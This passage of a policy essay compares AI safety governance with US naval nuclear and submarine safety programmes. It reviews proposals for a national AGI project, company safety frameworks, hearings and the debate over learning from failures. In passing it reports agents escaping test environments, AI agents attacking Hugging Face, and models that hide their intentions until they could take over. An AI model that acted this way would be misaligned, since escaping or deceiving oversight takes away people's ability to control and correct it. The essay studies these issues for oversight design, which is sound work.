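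Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The works on the early development of nuclear technology start from the discovery of fission in 1938. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord described how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to preserve their lead. Other authors studied the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will find AI proposals that lock in one country's lead equally unfair.

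Writers on international security use nuclear strategy to analyse competition between states. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war that would destroy both. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", countries don't try to seize a decisive lead because rivals could sabotage their AI facilities. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled a race to develop a risky technology and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

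Proposals for international AI institutions often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but most authors doubt that anyone could simply copy it. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than an international body can respond, and governments have had no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima. Some authors therefore want to control advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, who developed this idea, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

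The works on domestic safety regulation are the most recent and come closest to the concerns of the naval programmes. They draw on civilian nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. They recommend that developers show in advance that a system's risks fall below a set limit, and that a single outside body with its own technical experts oversee them. Some also propose that companies report incidents and near misses, or carry liability and insurance as nuclear operators do.

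Naval Reactors would support the advice about experts, but it is a poor example of an outside overseer because its director both runs the programme and sets its standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power stations that other organizations operate. Authors who expect private companies to keep developing AI have good reason to prefer the NRC as a model, which may explain why they leave out the Navy.

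Critics of the nuclear comparison say AI is too different from nuclear technology, since it is software with many uses and mostly in private hands. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without close similarity. She argues that it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid methods that failed or would not transfer, and makes ambitious ideas respectable because governments once took similar ones seriously. Her reply is persuasive about individual studies, but it makes the comparison as a whole hard to fault, since nuclear policies count in its favour whether or not they would transfer to AI.

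A negative lesson is informative only if the author knows why the original worked. The objection to an international inspectorate for AI is a good example, because it points out that nuclear inspectors can measure physical material, which software lacks. Hatz also repeats two warnings from her sources, that historical events cannot be rerun under different conditions and that the Baruch Plan is a single case.

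### Four texts on a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would follow if the US government took control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, but notes that a congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is based on a year of research into a similar question for the firm Gladstone AI and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and AI researchers.

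Both texts followed *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that some form of government AI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024), Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, asked more narrowly what the Energy Department could contribute to AI.

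| Text | Naval programmes | Main precedents | Who would run or oversee the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Not named | Manhattan Project, defence contracting, wartime nuclear pact with Britain | A partnership of government and companies, with the details left open |
| Poneman | Naval reactors listed among the Energy Department's duties | Manhattan Project contractors, national laboratories, Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Companies, with help from the department's laboratories and under a new law |
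| Harris and Harris | Not named in the chapters on control, chain of command and ownership | Chain of command for nuclear weapons | Companies under government supervision, probably by the Energy Department |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Not named | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, NRC, Manhattan Project's Interim Committee | The government, with a board of technical experts that can refuse permission |

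Among these texts, only Poneman's mentions naval reactors, in half a sentence about building and fuelling them. That passage lists what the Energy Department does and does not propose a way to run AI. Harris and Harris published their report with many passages blacked out, so the complete version may contain precedents that the public one does not. The four tests do not apply here, because none of these texts makes the naval comparison.

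### Borrowing from the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner argued that private companies could not handle superintelligence, AI much more capable than people. He thought that they could not protect it from Chinese spies, that competition would tempt some of them to neglect safety, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon. He also thought ordinary regulation was too slow for the decisions he expected. In his example, tests of the latest system are ambiguous, and the project's leaders must decide whether to delay the next system by three months just as they learn that China has stolen the current model.

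Aschenbrenner did not expect the government to employ every researcher. It might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the companies might merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture. He suggested that the Senate confirm the most important officials, because Congress and even the vice-president had not known about the Manhattan Project. He also asked how the checks and balances would work and what a sensible chain of command would look like, and complained that hardly anyone had tried to find out. Executive Order 12344 sets out some of this for naval propulsion, but he did not discuss it. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal agencies, is not the project he predicted.

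The Manhattan Project is better evidence that a government can build a new technology quickly than that it can operate one safely for decades. Ord's account of the Soviet spies in the project weakens Aschenbrenner's case, because he expects a government project to keep secrets that companies cannot. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Manhattan Project's scientists went ahead with the first bomb test although they thought there was a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. Several of them later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them reckless. She therefore wants the people who track China's progress to work separately from those who build the AI, so that nobody can exaggerate the threat to justify hurrying.

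Poneman thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project soon fails, because private companies own most of the talent, money and intellectual property in AI. He is more interested in the system of contractors that the project left behind. The government hired firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide to work under federal supervision, and contractors still run the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. He argues that the laboratories could test and support competing AI companies while keeping each one's secrets from the others, as the Idaho National Laboratory already does for companies designing reactors. The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and nearly 80 years of experience protecting nuclear secrets.

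Poneman writes that some 14,000 federal officials at the Department of Energy supervise more than 95,000 contractors "(at least theoretically!)", which suggests that supervision is difficult. Naval Reactors, half of which belongs to the same department, has a reputation for supervising contractors closely, but he doesn't ask how it does so. He recommends a comprehensive law on the deployment, use and export of AI, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but no safety board, internal auditors or separate team to monitor risk.

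Harris and Harris also think that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee a national project, because of its experience with infrastructure, energy, security and nuclear proliferation. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day. They therefore want the government to supervise at a high level and closely watch security, control of the AI and the integrity of the chain of command. Private investors would pay for more capable models and share in the profits, while the government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little incentive to fund.

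Their main concern is espionage and sabotage. After touring a data centre with former special forces operators, they reported that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. They want intelligence agencies to help design new sites from the start, since much of the protection cannot be added later. The blacked-out passages make these claims hard to check. If the claims are right, a project that follows every safety procedure could still lose its models to a less careful rival.

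### Who could stop the work

Harris and Harris took their ideas about authority from the control of nuclear weapons. Specialists told them that the president sometimes shares the power to launch with commanders, who hold delegated authority so that they can respond quickly. They concluded that an AI project should decide in advance which urgent decisions a few people may take and which must go to someone who answers to the public. They added that the project would need a way to check the instructions people give an AI system, because users can ask it for almost anything, while the crew of a nuclear weapon can do little except aim and launch.

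Harris and Harris want several leaders, each representing a different concern such as strategy, security or control of the AI, to sign off on decisions that might lead to a loss of control. This protects the project only if those leaders can refuse to sign, and Harris and Harris do not specify how many people must sign or which decisions count as major. They also adopt a former intelligence executive's suggestion of an ombudsman for AI control, a full-time technical expert with "some amount of authority" over development and deployment throughout the project. The ombudsman would report to the project's leaders, who would be under pressure to move fast, and Harris and Harris do not say whether those leaders could overrule the ombudsman.

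Harris and Harris want the project's overseers to talk directly and constantly to the people doing the technical work, because researchers told them that AI companies use policy teams to filter what officials hear. They would also protect whistleblowers and require staff to report problems. Rickover's resident representatives gave him a similar way around his contractors' managers, but Harris and Harris based their proposal on complaints from officials and researchers, not on the Navy's example.

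Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something much closer to a veto. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the power to approve or forbid both training a model with more computing power than before and using a finished model inside the project. The board would judge only technical safety and leave military and diplomatic strategy to others, which she hopes would limit the concentration of power. The board would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as the contractors working there.

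She chose the precedents for this board by how much power each had. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy in 1945, consulted four physicists who were not full members and whose recommendations were not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members, who by law must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The department must let them into its facilities and respond to their recommendations, but it may reject the recommendations. The NRC's five commissioners make binding rules, so she considers their powers the closest match. She also thinks that, unlike in nuclear regulation, there is no agreement on who counts as an expert in the dangers of advanced AI. One survey of 111 AI experts found that most had never heard of some basic concepts in AI safety.

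Before each major step, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. These steps would include starting training, moving to later stages of training, using the model within the project, and giving it access to more data or computers. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. These checkpoints would keep a schedule from limiting the tests, as one did with the Thresher's pipe joints, though Hastings-Woodhouse does not mention the submarine.

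Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and immediate danger. The halt would go through one designated person, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The staff member would have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She cites Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line, and aviation training that teaches junior crew to speak up. She concedes that a spy or saboteur could abuse this power. A weaker version would let staff request a pause instead of ordering one, but she warns that a reviewer might then act too late.

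Two further groups would check the project from inside:

- An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. She suggests a special inspector general, a post that the US government has created before for single programmes such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary government auditors are unlikely to know enough about AI.
- A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each possible disaster before every major step. It would have no part in deciding what to do about the risk, so that the wish to continue could not influence its estimates.

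Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to separate risk monitoring goes beyond the precedent she cites. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended clearly distinguishing between assessing risks and managing them. It did not recommend separate staffs, because it feared they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams and would have them meet regularly, perhaps every week. She admits that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so even a highly independent team might produce poor estimates.

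She could have cited SUBSAFE, which has a separate audit office, as a working example of such independence, but Naval Reactors would have supported the opposite arrangement.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers may be unable to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, and accepts that her rules would then require long pauses. Harris and Harris are more reluctant to slow down. They want the power to halt the project if control proves too difficult, but they call speed imperative and argue that the United States must establish and keep a substantial lead over China.

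The two texts also differ on international cooperation. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the government tell China that it had paused, share evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they consulted took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Both texts support research on chips that could show whether a country was keeping to an agreement, but such chips may take years to develop. Until they exist, the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan could stop an unsafe American project but could not verify that a Chinese one had stopped too. She acknowledges that fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the board's members accept.

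## AI company documents and testimony to legislators

AI executives and the legislators who question them seem to use the naval comparison even less than the researchers do. A limited search found no executive, employee or witness who cited Rickover, Naval Reactors or SUBSAFE in connection with AI. The search covered extracts from company safety policies, essays by executives and press coverage of hearings in the United States. It did not cover hearing transcripts or the British and Australian parliaments, so it may have missed comparisons that reporters did not mention. Companies and their critics do compare AI with other industries, mainly aviation, civilian nuclear power and banking. Because the search found no naval comparisons, this section does not apply the four tests.

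### Company safety policies

Since September 2023, AI companies have published policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them.

Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds. The company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model is close to having them. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it helps a novice create a known biological threat more than the tools of 2021 would have. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards even during development for models that reach the "Critical"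 level. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities each would require.

These definitions refer to threats and model abilities, not to the practice of any older industry. For its wider approach to risk, OpenAI cites standards written for AI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

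SUBSAFE holds a submarine back until the evidence is complete, whereas a threshold policy applies the stricter safeguards only after tests suggest that a model has a dangerous ability. If the tests miss the ability, the model gets the weaker safeguards. Seven of the twelve companies try to reduce this risk by promising tests designed to draw out everything a model can do.

Nine of the policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. METR's count includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy by itself, but a shipyard must ask the customer's engineers before departing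 from a SUBSAFE requirement.

### Safety cases from nuclear power and aviation

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. It presented the safety case as something to work towards, with a framework still to come.

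One of OpenAI's guidelines recommends storing transcripts of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter, which resembles SUBSAFE's record-keeping. But these transcripts mainly help people investigate incidents afterwards, and OpenAI did not mention the Navy.

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, two years after the US Navy created SUBSAFE, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, examine whether AI researchers have borrowed the method or only its name.

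They point out that two influential papers justify safety cases for AI by their use in dangerous industries. That justification works only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques that those industries use, and Feakins and colleagues find large differences:

- Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace begin a safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to release.
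- A safety case needs an argument that explains why the evidence supports each claim. One published AI example places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without the argument in between.
- An influential AI paper recommends reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

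Feakins and colleagues use aircraft engines to illustrate the first problem. Airlines can rely on an engine because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The comparison favours their argument, because aerospace engineers understand how a design decision affects an engine's strength, whereas AI developers know much less about how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour. Documenting every decision would not give AI developers the same confidence, but it would still let reviewers object before a company had paid for a finished model.

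Feakins and colleagues also criticise a paper that implies that arguments about an organization's culture and training matter only for less capable AI systems. They suggest instead that a more capable and opaque system has a greater need for a careful organization around it. Their view is close to Dietterich's, although they reach it through safety engineering rather than research on aircraft carriers.

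Under the British safety case approach, a regulator sets a goal and the developer argues that it has met the goal. SUBSAFE engineers instead write the requirements and ask for proof that each part complies. Safety cases suit AI better for now because there is no agreed list of requirements for a safe model. But they give more discretion to whoever judges the argument, and a weak judge may accept what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made.

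OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards the York researchers' position. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. These two stages resemble the Navy's reviews before and after sea trials. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In SUBSAFE, engineers and auditors always take part and hold a veto.

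### Amodei on aircraft and banks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has explained his choice of models in more detail. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opens by comparing political institutions' slow response to AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. McLemore and Jimenez made a similar complaint about the Navy in 2018, but they wanted a powerful insider who would build AI faster, while Amodei wanted an outside regulator that could keep up with the companies.

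The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. Qualified outsiders would have to test AI models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw it from use. The comparison relies on technical inspection before release and the inspector's power to refuse. SUBSAFE would have illustrated both, but the FAA is closer to Amodei's industry because it inspects products that private companies build for the public, while the Navy buys its own ships.

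Inspectors also need a way to measure danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that OpenAI had published eight days before Amodei's essay. It found that the proposal covered how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, the danger thresholds or the organizations that would do the assessing. The institute concluded that most of what would make the scheme work did not yet exist. Amodei's proposal would face the same shortage of methods. Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of accident statistics, but Navaie found that researchers have none for AI alignment.

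By September Amodei had become convinced that companies must slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

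Amodei's precedent was banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. He did not use Rickover's resident representatives, though they would have been an equally natural example. Bank supervisors, Rickover's representatives and embedded AI evaluators are all outsiders close enough to the work to see problems before the company reports them, but they differ in whom they answer to. Bank supervisors work for a government authority, and Rickover's representatives worked for the customer, who could refuse the product. An AI evaluator that enters under a voluntary commitment has neither kind of power behind it. The duties Amodei listed are to check and report, not to approve or refuse a release. He did ask governments to require other leading AI companies to accept embedded evaluators.

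In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed including them in legislation as one of five principles, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He also said that good practice has spread without a law. When job candidates chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon took more interest in the practice. This gives companies a reason to adopt practices that recruits can see and value, an incentive the Navy did not have to rely on because it was the customer.

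### Nuclear power and the atomic bomb

The closest approach to the naval argument came from David Robinson, writing for himself after he left OpenAI. He had led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, and overseen the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, summarized in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026), he argued that AI companies should work like the aviation or nuclear industry, with redundant safeguards and careful planning, so that an "inevitable human error" does not lead to disaster.

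Robinson blamed the summer's incidents on the "speed and flexibility" with which people at AI companies work. That diagnosis fits SUBSAFE's fixed procedures better than it fits high-reliability research. Perrow's objection to added safeguards could also be raised against Robinson's remedy. Robinson partly answers it by referring to careful planning, but planning is harder when a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, a problem he raised himself.

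Executives and officials who mention nuclear technology more often refer to the bomb. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian-language digest of a *Foreign Affairs* article, reports that Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard, the physicist who urged secrecy about fission. It also says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how to regulate AI. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in February 2025 US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

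The focus on weapons may explain why the documents and testimony leave out the Navy. For someone worried about which country will build the most powerful AI first, the Manhattan Project is more relevant than a shipyard's weld records. The Navy's methods are more relevant to the safety of each new model.

### Hearings in 2026

In 2003 the House Science Committee invited the admirals responsible for Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE to advise on the space shuttle. The witnesses named in reports of three American hearings on AI in 2026 were current and former AI company staff and people from METR and a university. None of them were from the Navy.

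The Senate Commerce Committee discussed the Hugging Face attack at a hearing in July. EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, a reprinted press release from Senator Maria Cantwell, quotes Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University. He wanted the government to have biologists and nuclear weapons experts, including those at the national laboratories, test models before release. He and Cantwell opposed letting companies certify themselves. Ramzanali said that no other field with comparable dangers accepts "paperwork being the response". SUBSAFE complicates that remark because it depends on an enormous amount of paperwork, though independent reviewers check it.

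On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Its chairman, Josh Hawley, compared AI with ordinary manufactured goods, whose makers must pay when a faulty product hurts someone. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that this put him at odds with the White House, which had just reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord's "morally binding" promises as unenforceable. Liability gives a company a financial reason to be careful but leaves it to decide how, and victims can sue only after the harm, whereas certification takes place before a product enters service.

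Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that AI agents now act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This is a difficulty for schemes such as SUBSAFE, which assume that a person can inspect each job and sign for the result. Painter asked for more public information about what models can do, how well the safeguards work and what has gone wrong.

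The New York City Council questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath on 5 October. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) reports that the first three agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a city subpoena. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that moving fast and breaking things might suit a "photo-sharing app" but not the most powerful technology ever built. Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026) adds that a former insider compared the industry's safety fixes to duct tape that will fall off later.

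The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the four companies how likely a catastrophe was, and none of them could give a figure. She called the answers "troubling at best". SUBSAFE certification does not require such a figure. A company could in principle say whether the evidence for each of its safeguards was complete without knowing the overall probability. None of the reported questions were about whether that evidence was complete.

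## Authors who draw the opposite lesson

Scharre doubted that other armed forces could meet the submarine force's standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, have a more basic doubt about AI developers. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and on the book's website they use submarines to explain why measuring and monitoring AI would not prevent this. Two papers from 2026 draw on much the same accident research as the admirers of high-reliability organizations do, but liken AI companies to the organizations that failed.

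### Submarines and engineering maturity

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* mentions submarines but is mostly about the Titan, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, two and a half miles down. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges and told critics that these would warn of a failure. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, objected that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. He refused to authorize tests with people on board until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency.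 After a few more deep dives without trouble, the Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone on board.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that readings are of little use to people with no theory of which ones are dangerous. They think AI companies are in OceanGate's position, except that outside experts understood submersibles well enough to foresee the Titan's problem and explain the wreck, and nobody could do that for a superintelligence. They add that early submarines, including military ones, often crashed, flooded or exploded, and that engineers learned from these accidents until military submarines rarely imploded. They argue that AI cannot mature this way, because a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

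As evidence that the field is immature, they point to how companies respond to smaller failures. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the site, NASA traced it to a probable cause, wiring with worn insulation near a coolant line that tended to leak. Six of the seven spacecraft it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model flatters its users, sometimes to the point of feeding their delusions, its developer retrains it until it does so less often, without finding out what inside the model caused the behaviour.

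Yudkowsky and Soares accept that theory can sometimes replace trial and error. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, they describe the Manhattan Project physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the risk, and one of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave if the chance came out above 3 in a million. Hastings-Woodhouse cited the episode as a sign of recklessness, but Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show what a field needs if it cannot allow a single accident. They think alignment research has nothing comparable.

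Yudkowsky and Soares also compare NASA's limit for a crewed launch, a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, with Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. NASA's figure is a design requirement and Amodei's is a personal guess, so the comparison concerns the risk people will accept rather than measured risk. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think better standards would be enough. They write that nobody could build superintelligence safely under current conditions, however cautious their engineering. That would include a developer with its own SUBSAFE.

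### How the Navy learned

The Navy's history only partly supports the claim about trial and error. In the decades before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes every three years on average, according to Sullivan's testimony, reproduced by SpaceRef. It had many accidents to learn from, but losses became rare only after it created an organization to check the work. Engineers also learn from near misses. An article by NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, quotes a speaker who values them because investigators can examine them in detail and find related problems.

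Rickover's reactors are a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares. Nuclear propulsion was new around 1950, yet the naval program's official record includes no reactor accidents for engineers to learn from. They learned from Rickover's land-based prototype instead. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that physicists already understood fission, which is the exception they allow.

A field can also prevent the next accident without fully explaining the last one. The National Interest's *How the Tragic Sinking of Two Nuclear Submarines Transformed the U.S. Navy* reports that the court of inquiry considered three scenarios for the sinking and could not be certain which was right. The Navy set up SUBSAFE anyway, because it needed only a short list of plausible causes and a remedy that covered them. AI developers can sometimes do the same, for example by closing the holes through which agents escaped from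 a test environment without knowing why the agents left. The remedy is less durable for AI, however, because a more capable model might search for new holes, which seawater does not do.

The Titan is also a weaker example of immature theory than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. By their own account, experts knew what was likely to go wrong and Lochridge had asked for the right test. Mature theory did not protect the passengers because Lochridge lacked the authority that SUBSAFE gives its engineers to insist on the test, and the company could fire him.

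Yudkowsky and Soares pass only the test about differences, because they say why AI developers cannot learn as submarine builders did and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. They do not name a naval practice or explain how one works. Their advice would be the same if naval history had been different, because they make the same argument with Apollo, air travel and alchemy. Their use of the naval example is therefore rhetorical under the scoring rule, although the difference they point to is the main reason for their conclusion.

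### Can AI fail at lower stakes first?

Arnold had worried that AI research gives slow and vague feedback. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important feedback comes only once, and too late. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replies to them most directly in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He argues that AI systems gain abilities gradually and at different times, so there will be many failures of growing size before one that could kill everyone. He thinks researchers can learn from those failures which safety methods keep working as models improve. He also objects that their book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned.

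Barak doubts that models could hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks that if many copies from several companies were considering escape, some would get caught. He thinks things could still go badly, because current alignment methods will not scale and people may explain away one failure after another. In that case, he writes, humanity would have had many shots and missed them all.

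Yudkowsky answered in the discussion below the essay that gradual progress does not close the gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Methods that researchers develop on one side still have to work on the other. He and Soares compare the problem to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. Another participant made the difficulty more precise by supposing that models become able to hide their intentions reliably at one level of ability, and able to take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could study the models that hide badly, but would have to trust that their findings held for the ones that hide well.

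Authors disagree partly about whether a decisive moment exists. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea of a single critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning roughly that they could take over if they tried. Barak objects to treating takeover as one event, though he accepts that AI systems built deeply enough into the world's infrastructure could cause extinction if all of them turned malicious at once.

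The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 looks like the kind of failure Barak expected. It was serious, people survived to investigate it, and it helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down. Yudkowsky and Soares had written a year earlier that humanity met such warnings with "a collective shrug". But the agents that broke in were not hiding until they could win, so researchers can learn little from the incident about a model that would hide. The Navy had a milder form of this problem. Only a deep dive tests a whole submarine, but engineers can test its joints beforehand. AI researchers cannot give a model a real chance of taking over and then withdraw it.

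The argument is therefore a strong case against planning to learn from accidents, but it is weaker as proof of what will happen. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it remains unclear how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barak's reply mainly concerns the last question.

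### Drift in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI companies are prone to drift towards disaster however capable their models become, even if they never reach superintelligence. They describe four mechanisms behind the normalization of deviance and match each to a past disaster and to conditions in AI development.

| Mechanism | Past disaster | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
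| Production pressure | Challenger: the night before launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned about the cold, but had to prove the launch unsafe to stop it | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, turns safety tests into obstacles |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger: each flight that survived eroded seals made the next approval easier | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model is safe |
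| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: operators improvised around small faults, and the information never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on a release, or may not bind them |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw | Companies write, carry out and enforce the policies that are meant to restrain them |

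Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA and Boeing were. NASA had mature procedures, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. The leading AI companies are little more than a decade old, show all four mechanisms at once, and build systems that are harder to inspect.

Their boldest claim is that an organization can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Challenger supports it well, since the engineers objected through the proper channel and managers with the authority to overrule them did so. Three Mile Island does not support it, because by Barkett and colleagues' own account the operators' habits had moved far from the written procedures. That is closer to the neglect that one reader of Arnold's essay predicted for imported rules. The 737 MAX partly supports the claim. Self-certification was part of the official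 system, but *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that Boeing suppressed many safety activities and did not tell pilots about important differences in the new software.

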